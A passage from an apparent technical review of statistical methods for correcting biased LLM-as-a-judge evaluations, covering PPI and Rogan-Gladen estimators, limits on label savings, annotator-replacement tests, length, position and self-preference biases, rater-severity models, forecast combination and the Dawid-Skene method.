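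Rogan-Gladen and PPI++ differ most when the judge is weak. With a J of 0.1, Rogan-Gladen would multiply the two-point difference in the example by ten and give 68%, while PPI++ would give about 48%. Fiedler also finds that PPI++ gets worse more gradually as J falls, but advises more caution with any estimate from a judge with a low J, whichever method produced it.

The paper's simulations used 2,000 outputs, and people graded about 20, 100 or 200 of them. The judges were right 60% to 80% of the time on both good and bad outputs. Intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from PPI. For the weakest judge, with a J of 0.2, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. With about 20 labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased, because a sample that small may include only two or three good outputs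 for estimating sensitivity.

The paper also used human votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges on between 414 and 494 comparisons per pair of models, and a random 10% of the votes served as labels. J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the methods gave these 90% intervals for the win rate:

| Method | Average width of interval | How often it contained the true win rate |
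|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Not comparable | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on judge and models |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points | 100% |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points | Slightly over 90% |
| PPI++ and efficient estimator | 27 to 30 points | About 90% |

The study did not include a baseline that used only the human labels. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 labels in each split would alone give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The results therefore show that PPI++ is much safer than Rogan-Gladen with weak judges, but not that these judges made the estimates more precise.

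These comparisons all assume that people label outputs from the system being scored. The Rogan-Gladen estimator can instead use error rates measured elsewhere, if they also hold for that system, but PPI can't. A plain-language summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes the approach based on average errors as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same labelling budget.

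### Why the savings are limited

The number of labels a judge can save depends on the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. If the correlation is r and the judge can grade as many outputs as needed, PPI++ with the ideal weight makes each label worth

1 / (1 − r²)

labels. In the example r² is 0.24, so 200 labels do the work of about 264. Making each label worth ten would take a correlation of about 0.95.

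Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than this with pass-or-fail verdicts. They also prove that r² is at most one half when the judge's verdicts match the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are good. With such a judge, no unbiased correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides.

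For example, suppose a model answers 980 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge misgrades 20 answers. At best, the judge flags all 20 wrong answers and 20 correct ones. The 960 unflagged answers are all correct, but each of the 40 flagged answers is equally likely to be correct or wrong. The uncertainty about those 40 leaves 51% of the original variance, so each human label is worth 1.96 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead misses ten wrong answers and flags ten correct ones, each human label is worth only 1.3.

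The general argument takes a few steps. Let b be the share of the model's outputs that are good:

- Someone who ignores the judge and guesses that every output is good will be wrong about 1 − b of them. A judge that errs at least this often does not make a better guess possible.
- Among outputs with the same verdict, suppose a share s is good. The best guess is wrong for the smaller of s and 1 − s. The remaining variance is s(1 − s), which is at least half of that smaller share, because the larger one is at least a half.
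- Averaged over the verdicts, the remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2.
- Without the judge, the variance is b(1 − b), which is less than 1 − b. At least half of it therefore remains after using the judge.

Developers most need to evaluate new models, which are often better than any available judge. In that case, the limit can be even tighter. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the new model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Whenever the new model is wrong, the judge has the same wrong answer and marks it correct. The only answers the judge marks wrong are therefore correct ones. Dorner and colleagues show that each human label combined with the judge's scores is then worth at most 1.125 human labels used alone.

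### Savings in practice

The savings in experiments were usually below the limit. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. The best possible value of a label was below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was also below two when GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

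Having the judge report a probability instead of a pass or fail helped but did not remove the limit. When Llama 3.1 405B judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, each human label was still worth less than two labels used without the judge. For Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, each label was worth slightly more than two.

Analyzing each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately made little difference. The value was below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged Claude, the stronger model, but exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4.

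Earlier work found similar or smaller gains. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) applied essentially the same correction to the automatic metrics of its time. In examples using news summaries, each human label used with the correction was worth only 1.03 to 1.16 labels used without it. Dorner and colleagues reviewed later studies of PPI for language models, in which the gain rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

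Newer judges do not necessarily save many more human labels when those labels are preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with the human choice in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between models. If its mistakes were evenly spread between the two sides and each side won half the time, each human label combined with the judge's verdicts would be worth about 1.16 human labels used alone.

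The limit of two rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it grades. If it makes a fraction ε as many, the limit is 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could make each label worth up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many could make it worth up to 20. The actual savings in labels still depend on the correlation.

Dorner and colleagues expect such an advantage where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. A developer can also save many labels by using a strong judge to evaluate a cheaper, weaker model. Reusing the judge's error rates from another model avoids the limit too, provided those rates hold for the new model.

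### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Sometimes a developer wants a judge to take over from raters altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding when this is justified. Their test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, compare how closely the judge and the omitted rater each match the remaining raters.
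2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the omitted rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The allowance is 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd-workers.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a statistical adjustment for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

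Suppose the judge matches the other raters at least as well as a crowd-worker does on 80% of items, and the crowd-worker matches them at least as well as the judge does on 85%. Subtracting the 10-point allowance from the crowd-worker's 85% leaves 75%. If the judge's 80% is higher than 75% by a statistically significant margin, the judge counts as beating the crowd-worker, even though it matches the other raters slightly less often.

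Calderon and colleagues tried the test on six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ten datasets ranging from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. With a basic prompt, at least one model passed on each of eight datasets. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on a ninth, SummEval, which contains ratings of summaries, but none passed on MT-Bench.

Results also varied within a task. On the skin lesions, every model tested passed for colour features, but the models did poorly on shape features such as asymmetry.

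The test compares the judge with the available raters, so a high rate of agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass. In a task with 16 types of word association, pairs of raters agreed with each other only 33% of the time, and GPT-4o passed despite matching the majority of raters on only 38% of items. On MT-Bench, pairs of raters agreed 66% of the time, and GPT-4o failed despite matching the majority on 68% of items.

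The original test requires the same raters to grade every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's verdict, and measures agreement within each set of three. The judge passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

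The tests covered 201 combinations of 18 models and 20 datasets. Judges passed in 35% of them when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. About 100 items were often enough.

One image dataset had independent correct labels, which allowed a check on the test. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average rater, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

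Passing the test means little if the human raters hardly agree with each other. In simulations, even a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

A judge that passes a test may still need its average score corrected. Suppose half of a system's outputs are good. Each rater mislabels 15% of the outputs, equally often in both directions, while the judge mislabels only 10%, always by labelling a bad output good. The judge is more accurate than any of the raters and could pass either test, but its raw score is 60%, while the raters' average is the correct 50%. If the developer chose the test items at random from the outputs being scored, they can reuse the same human labels to correct the judge's average with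 PPI.

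## Adjusting scores for known causes of bias

The Rogan-Gladen estimator and PPI correct a judge's average without identifying why the judge errs. When a developer suspects a particular cause, such as a preference for long answers, regression can estimate how much that feature adds to the score and remove it. The method has two steps:

1. Fit an equation that predicts the judge's verdict from the quality of the answer and from a *nuisance feature*, which is a feature that affects the verdict but shouldn't.
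2. Use the equation to predict the verdict with the nuisance feature held equal for every system.

Suppose a judge scores two systems out of 100. System A averages 74 with answers of about 500 words, and System B averages 70 with answers of about 200 words. Within each system, scores rise by two points for every extra 100 words. At that rate, A's predicted average would be 68 if its answers were as short as B's, so B would lead by two points instead of trailing by four.

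The two-point figure comes from comparing long and short answers by the same system. If every answer from A had 500 words and every answer from B had 200, no regression could separate the effect of length from the difference between the systems.

This adjustment avoids the cost of collecting human labels, but without them the data can't show whether the longer answers deserved their extra points.

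### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge compares each answer from the model under evaluation with an answer from a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. Its win rate against its own standard answers should be 50%, but in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised it to 64% by asking the model for as much detail as possible and lowered it to 23% by asking for concise answers.

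Their correction predicts the *log-odds* of a win, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has log-odds of 1, and a 27% chance has log-odds of −1. For an evaluated model m and a baseline b, the equation is

log-odds of a win = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ

- **Model:** θₘ − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the two models.
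- **Length:** d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The function tanh levels off at 1, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from becoming longer still.
- **Instruction:** γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b lets the evaluated model cope with difficult instructions better or worse than the baseline does.

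Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. For example, a model might have a quality difference of −0.4, a φ of 1 and an instruction term of zero. When its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its log-odds of winning are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, a 59% chance. When the answers are the same length, the log-odds are −0.4, a 40% chance.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 42% to 52% under the same requests for detail or brevity. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes increased from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence of a real improvement.

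The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that beat the baseline at a similar length. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The correction therefore raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2% and barely affected models whose answers had not been manipulated.

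A simpler correction averages two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers. It was much easier to exploit. The same method of shortening answers raised the win rate by 41 points, because it left only a few favourable examples in one of the two groups.

### When longer answers are better

The main objection to length control is that an answer may be longer because it is more complete. The length term measures whether a model wins more often on questions where its answer is relatively long. If those answers are longer because there was more worth saying, holding length equal removes credit for real quality. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if both models' answers had the same length, but a developer may want to know which model gives better answers at the lengths they normally produce.

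Controlling for length brought AlpacaEval scores into closer agreement with Chatbot Arena, which suggests that the adjustment removed more bias than information about quality. This evidence is indirect because Arena voters may also favour longer answers.

Reference labels on the same pairs can separate a judge's bias toward length from real differences in quality. Suppose careful reviewers prefer the longer answer in 62% of pairs and the judge prefers it in 70%. Quality accounts for 12 of the judge's 20 percentage points above an even split, and the other eight are bias. In a regression, the developer would include both length and the reference label as predictors. The length effect then measures how much the judge's verdict changes with length among answers that reviewers rated equally.

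*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures length bias relative to people in this way. On average, judges favoured longer answers 4.7 points more than people did. The gap was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, while two small models favoured length about two points less than people. People also often preferred longer answers. In Hindi, they judged the longer answer more relevant in 85.6% of comparisons, so removing the judges' entire preference for length would also remove most of their agreement with people.

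Experiments can also change length and quality independently. A developer can pad an answer with repetition, have reviewers confirm that the longer version is no better, and measure how much the score rises. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment in which Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues matched long medical answers with unrelated questions. This removed the answers' quality without changing their length, but some judges still scored them highly.

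A test set can hide a judge's bias toward more informative answers if it contains too few cases where those answers are wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges of answers about images. The more informative answer was misleading in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the 32% to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

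Newer measurements disagree about how much length bias remains. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B had the largest excess in *PRIMEAPE* but were among the judges with almost no preference for length in *Reliability without Validity*. There, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for both. But the two studies used different tasks, and a correlation with length does not isolate bias, because even a perfect judge would show a positive correlation wherever longer answers were better.

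### Position bias

Position bias is a preference for the answer shown first, or for the one shown second, in a comparison. It is easier to correct than length bias because the order is unrelated to the quality of the answers. A developer can present each pair in both orders and average the verdicts, or randomise the order and add a position term to the regression.

In *Reliability without Validity*, the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, 12.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 with Qwen 3 8B. Yet Qwen was the most consistent judge when the researchers repeated the same comparisons, so it would have looked like the best judge if they had checked only for consistency.

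Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders removes position bias but cannot recover a preference that the judge never expressed. *BayesJudge* (2026) had judges compare summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 pairs, and in 794 of those it chose the summary shown second both times. Averaging turns each of these pairs into a tie, which gives no information about which summary is better.

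A judge that changes its choice when the options are swapped is not always guessing. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to choose between an original machine-learning study and a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 often chose correctly in only one of the two orders. In 92% of those cases, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw.

### Self-preference

A model may rank its own answers highly because they are good, so a measure of self-preference needs a comparison with other judges. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real scientific requests, uses

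self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's average for others) − (peers' score for it − peers' average for others)

Suppose a judge gives itself 7 and other models an average of 5, while its peers give it 6.5 and the others 6. The judge rates itself 2 points above the others and its peers rate it 0.5 above, so its self-preference is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points. The subtraction removes the effects of the judge's general strictness and the peer-rated quality of its answers. Grok 4.5's self-preference was only 0.11 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.83, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard, even though it was the strictest judge overall.

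More capable judges do not reliably favour their own answers less. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 questions, and two other models scored every answer out of ten. Each of the 20 then compared its own answers with answers whose scores were within a quarter of a point. To measure self-preference, the researchers took how often a model chose its own answer in both orders and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

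Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

Thirteen of the 20 judges could pick the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference was large. Of these, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others and three did neither. Across all 20, the correlation between this ability and self-preference is only about 0.17, based on the published figures. More reasoning doesn't seem to help either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that higher reasoning effort slightly improved two judges' accuracy without reducing their self-preference.

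These results depend on whether the paired answers were equal in quality. Three experts sorted 1,000 deliberately difficult cases by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic classification of pairs 79.8% of the time. If a model's own answers were slightly better than their scores indicated, part of its apparent self-preference reflected a real difference in quality.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference in blind judging once they controlled for quality and severity. However, judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whoever had produced it. In medicine, by contrast, Ansari and colleagues found large self-preference in blind judging, which shrank slightly when they revealed which model wrote each answer. Hiding names is therefore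 a sensible precaution, but it does not replace measuring the bias.

Changing the judging procedure can reduce self-preference before any statistical correction. Yang and colleagues asked four strongly self-preferring judges to choose the better answer on five separate criteria and took the majority verdict. This reduced their self-preference by 31.5% on average. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes increased self-preference.

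### Estimating several biases together

Biases can overlap. A judge may appear to favour its own answers because it favours long ones and its own are long. Estimating the effects of authorship and length in one equation can separate them if the judge's own answers are not always longer.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, propose Bayesian generalised linear models for this purpose. A *generalised linear model* is a regression that can predict outcomes such as grades or wins. The Bayesian version gives a range of plausible values for each effect. For scores from 1 to 10, one of their equations is

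underlying score = overall average + grader effect + model effect + effect of this grader on this model

Estimated cut-offs then convert the underlying score into one of the ten grades. Each term answers a different question:

- The grader effect shows whether a judge or rater is strict or lenient.
- The model effect shows which system scores higher after allowing for that strictness.
- The effect of a grader on a particular model can reveal self-preference.

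Other versions add the difficulty of each question or, for pairwise comparisons, a separate length effect for each grader. The framework can also group graders by type, to estimate the average difference between human raters and AI judges. A grader that has given few scores then gets an estimate closer to the average for its type.

The fitted equation can also predict what would happen without a bias. In one example, graders agreed less than they would by chance, but predicted agreement was much higher after the researchers removed each grader's average strictness. Most of the disagreement therefore came from some graders being consistently stricter than others. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at ICML 2026, describes the same framework. Both papers use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but do not measure any real judge's bias.

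### Harsh and lenient raters

Educational testing has a long-established correction for raters who differ in strictness. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) traces the many-facet Rasch model to work by Linacre in 1989. For pass-or-fail grades, its equation is

log-odds of a pass = ability − item difficulty − rater severity

Suppose System A has an ability of 1 and System B has an ability of 0, on items with a difficulty of 0. A harsh rater has a severity of 1 and a lenient rater has a severity of −1. The equation gives these pass rates:

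| | Harsh rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 88% |
| System B | 27% | 73% |

Both raters pass System A more often than System B. But if the harsh rater grades 80% of A's outputs and 20% of B's, the raw pass rates are 58% for A and 64% for B, which makes B look better. The model corrects for this by estimating each rater's severity from how different raters grade outputs of the same system. The log-odds of passing differ by 2 between the raters on either system, and by 1 between the systems for either rater. With a rater of average severity, A would pass 73% of the time and B 50%.

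This requires some overlap in the work raters grade. If the harsh rater graded only A and the lenient rater only B, no calculation could separate severity from ability. The model also measures severity only relative to other raters. If all of them are too lenient, the model will not reveal the shared error without reference labels.

The same method can place AI judges on the same scale as human raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026) did this for hate speech and found that every model tested flagged content more readily than the median human rater. Models from the same company sometimes differed greatly in severity, so the developer is a poor guide to how strict a judge will be.

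For longer scales, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a version of the model with a threshold between each pair of neighbouring grades. The standard model assumes that raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity stays constant. Newer versions relax these assumptions but have more quantities to estimate.

### Judges that accept too readily

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, combines regression with the error rates used in the Rogan-Gladen formula. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged all of it. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found only about 7.5% of it invalid.

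Most judges had a sensitivity above 96% but a specificity below 25%. Their overall accuracy was still high because little of the feedback was invalid.

The regression applies the equation behind the Rogan-Gladen estimator to every pairing of a feedback-writing model with a judge. The 14 models and 14 judges produce 196 raw scores, from which the regression estimates 42 quantities: a true rate for each model, and a sensitivity and specificity for each judge. Estimates of the true rates tend to be too high when they are based on raw scores alone. Jain and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the estimates depart from values measured with human labels, and weight specificity ten times as heavily as sensitivity.

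The method was tested by leaving out the labels for some models and predicting those models' true rates. With no human labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one model, the regression matched the best voting rule tested, and with labels for five, it reduced the error to 1.2 points.

That last figure is less impressive than it first appears. With five of the six models labelled, only one remains for testing, so 1.2 points is the average error over six tests. The true rates were also similar, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing the average of the other five models would have missed by about 2.3 points. The regression roughly halved that error, using about 5,000 labelled pieces of feedback.

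Like the Rogan-Gladen estimator, the method requires each judge's error rates to be the same for new models, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. Suppose a judge has 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, but its sensitivity is one point lower for a new model. At these high true rates, the corrected rate from that judge alone would be more than four points too low.

### When a bias changes between tasks

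A regression that combines different tasks can miss large biases within each one. Suppose a judge adds five points to long essays and subtracts five from long programming answers. With equal amounts of data from both, the estimated length effect may be zero, in which case the correction changes nothing. If the developer estimates the effect on essays and applies it to programming answers, the correction subtracts another five points from the long ones and doubles the error.

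Real biases vary this much in size, and sometimes in direction:

- **Writing style:** In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two judges heavily penalised informal language and non-native phrasing in essays, but barely did so in mathematics and programming.
- **Position:** Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias on the general conversations in *Reliability without Validity*, but one of the most visible position effects in *Tampered ML*. Judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first answer on average, while all three in *BayesJudge* leaned towards the second.
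- **Length:** *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judges on six datasets. Accuracy generally fell as outputs became longer on three datasets, but not on the others.

A developer can let a feature's effect differ by task, but each task then needs enough data of its own. A hierarchical model, like the one that groups graders by type, can make the task estimates less noisy by pulling each one towards the overall average. For an unusual task with few labels, this pull can give the correction the wrong sign.

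A developer can check whether a correction carries over to other tasks by fitting it on some tasks and applying it to another that has reference labels. If the corrected scores are further from those labels than the raw scores are, that task needs its own correction or none.

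## Combining several biased judges or raters

A developer with several judges can average their scores so that opposite biases cancel. If one judge scores four points too high and another scores four points too low, their average is right. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, give such cancellation as one reason combined economic forecasts can be more accurate than individual ones. But a bias that all the judges share stays in the average.

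Averaging also reduces the errors that vary from one output to the next. How much it reduces them depends on how often the judges make the same errors. Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The average then has an error variance of

σ² × [ r + (1 − r)/n ]

Adding judges shrinks (1 − r)/n but leaves r unchanged. With r at 0.5, the variance is 0.55σ² with ten judges and 0.505σ² with a hundred. Two independent judges would reach 0.5σ², which no number of these correlated judges can beat.

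In general, n correlated judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This *effective number of judges* can never exceed 1/r:

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

The correlation that matters is between the judges' errors, so measuring it requires reference labels. Two excellent judges give similar scores because both are accurate, and that similarity is harmless.

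### Weighting sources by their past errors

Economists have combined forecasts for decades, and they eventually learn the outcome, which reveals each forecaster's error. A calibration set provides the same information about judges. In 1969, Bates and Granger proposed choosing the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. For two sources whose errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of r, the weight on source 1 is

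w₁ = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

and source 2 gets the remainder. Suppose one judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and another's have 20:

- If their errors are independent, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined error has a standard deviation of 8.9 points, compared with 10 for the better judge alone and 11.2 for a simple average.
- If the correlation is 0.5, the weights are 1 and 0, so the weaker judge adds nothing.
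- If the correlation is 0.7, the weights are 1.18 and −0.18. When the weaker judge scores an output much higher than the better judge does, both have probably scored it too high, so the formula lowers the score.

With more than two sources, the calculation uses the error variance of each source and the correlation of every pair. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that the combined forecast is unbiased if the individual forecasts are. The weights do not remove a bias that the sources share.

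Granger and Ramanathan (1984) showed how to estimate weights by regression, and one version of their method also removes constant biases. It predicts the outcome from all the forecasts and an intercept:

outcome = a + w₁ × forecast 1 + w₂ × forecast 2 + …

If one judge scores five points too high and has a weight of 0.8, and another scores three points too high and has a weight of 0.2, the intercept a will be −4.6, which cancels their combined bias. Hendry and Clements show that when the weights sum to one, including an intercept is equivalent to correcting each forecast's average bias before combining the forecasts. Granger and Ramanathan also considered versions without an intercept, which suit sources that are already unbiased.

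### Why simple averages are hard to beat

In practice, a simple average often outperforms a weighted one, even though optimal weights should do at least as well as equal ones. Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. Wang and colleagues trace it from early reviews to the M4 forecasting competition, where an equally weighted combination came third on yearly data.

*Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (Capistrán and Timmermann, 2008) compared methods of combining forecasts on 14 economic variables from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists. All three of Granger and Ramanathan's regressions did worse than the simple average.

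The main explanation is that estimating the weights adds error. For ten sources, the optimal weights depend on ten variances and 45 correlations. Capistrán and Timmermann ran simulations in which equal weights really were the best choice, and measured how much the regression's estimated weights raised the mean squared error:

| Forecasters | Past outcomes | Increase over the simple average |
|---|---|---|
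| 4 | 200 | 2% |
| 20 | 200 | 13% |
| 20 | 50 | 79% |

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) discusses several other explanations. Weights fitted to old data can become wrong when the economy changes. Analysts often remove bad forecasts before combining the rest, which leaves sources that deserve similar weights. Researchers may also be less likely to emphasise the simple average when it performs badly.

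Qian and colleagues warn against always using a simple average, because adding a poor or redundant source can make the average much worse. A panel with three versions of one model counts that model's mistakes three times. If one source is about as accurate as any combination could be, averaging it with weaker sources only adds error. The developer should then try to identify that source rather than the best mixture.

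### Correcting the average

Capistrán and Timmermann propose a compromise that keeps the simple average and corrects it with a regression:

corrected forecast = α + β × average forecast

This method requires estimating only two numbers, α and β, however many forecasters there are. The intercept α removes the average of the individual biases, even if they differ greatly. The method also works when forecasters join and leave the survey, although this turnover often leaves too little overlap to estimate correlations between them.

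In simulations, the corrected average beat the simple average in six of seven designs. The exception was the design in which equal weights were best and the forecasts had no bias. On the survey data, Capistrán and Timmermann applied the correction only when it fitted past outcomes sufficiently better than the simple average. This reduced the error for nearly half of the 14 variables, including consumer prices and unemployment. The variables that improved tended to be those whose average forecast had been clearly biased.

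A developer can do the same with a panel's average score and a calibration set. But the correction applies only to a particular mix of judges. If the most lenient judge leaves the panel, the average bias falls and the old intercept subtracts too much. The correction also becomes inaccurate if the judges' own biases change.

Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, propose adding half of the last combined forecast's error (the outcome minus the forecast) to the next combined forecast. They tried this on Bates and Granger's original example, two sets of monthly forecasts of passenger miles flown in 1953. The individual forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, their average had 150, and the corrected average had 103.

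The correction did not help every month. The average forecast was 21 too low in March, so the correction added 10.5 to the April forecast and cut its error from 20 to 9.5. It then added 10 to the May forecast, which was already 3 too high, and raised its error to 13.

The method works only if consecutive errors are similar. If errors average zero and each has a correlation of c with the next, adding back half the last error multiplies the mean squared error by 1.25 − c, so it helps only when c is above 0.25. In the 1953 example, c was about 0.54.

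Liu and Vasnev also tested the correction on one-quarter-ahead forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. When they excluded 2020 to 2022, the correction reduced the typical error by 14% for unemployment and 15% for both GDP and industrial production, but did not help with consumer prices. When they included those pandemic years, it made the unemployment forecasts 16% worse.

Even the favourable results depend on information that forecasters would not have had, because the official figure for the last quarter comes out after they make the next forecast. When it used only errors known at the time, the best correction reduced the error in unemployment forecasts by about 1% and barely improved forecasts of the other variables. A developer correcting a panel this way would need reference labels for each batch of outputs before scoring the next.

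### Estimating error rates without reference labels

All the methods so far compare sources with known outcomes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate error rates when the outcomes are unknown. Dawid and Skene were working with patient records, where several observers may disagree and nobody knows the true answer. Their method uses patterns of agreement, because a judge that often agrees with accurate judges is probably accurate too.

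Toloka's documentation for its *DawidSkene* software describes two calculations that the method alternates between, one for the true labels and one for the error rates. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a developer can run it as follows:

1. Give each output a provisional label, such as the majority verdict.
2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate the share of good outputs and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
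3. Use these rates to calculate the chance that each output is good, given the verdicts it received.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting an output with a 70% chance of being good as 0.7 of a good output and 0.3 of a bad one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three judges grade 1,000 outputs, half of which are good. Judge A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%, on good and bad outputs alike, and their errors are independent. The procedure sees only their verdicts, which would on average divide like this:

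| A | B | C | Outputs | Majority label | Chance of being good, first estimate | Chance of being good, final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 220 | Good | 99% | 98% |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | 150 | Good | 95% | 96% |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | 70 | Good | 74% | 77% |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | 60 | Bad | 34% | 60% |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | 60 | Good | 66% | 40% |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | 70 | Bad | 26% | 23% |
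| Fail | Fail | Pass | 150 | Bad | 5% | 4% |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | 220 | Bad | 1% | 2% |

Scored against the majority labels, A appears to be right 88% of the time, B 86% and C 70%. B and C look better than they are because their votes helped determine the labels.

Step 3 combines these rates. A good output gets a pass from A and fails from B and C with probability 0.88 × 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.037. For a bad output, the probability is 0.12 × 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.072. Half the outputs are good, so the chance that an output with these verdicts is good is 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.072), or 34%.

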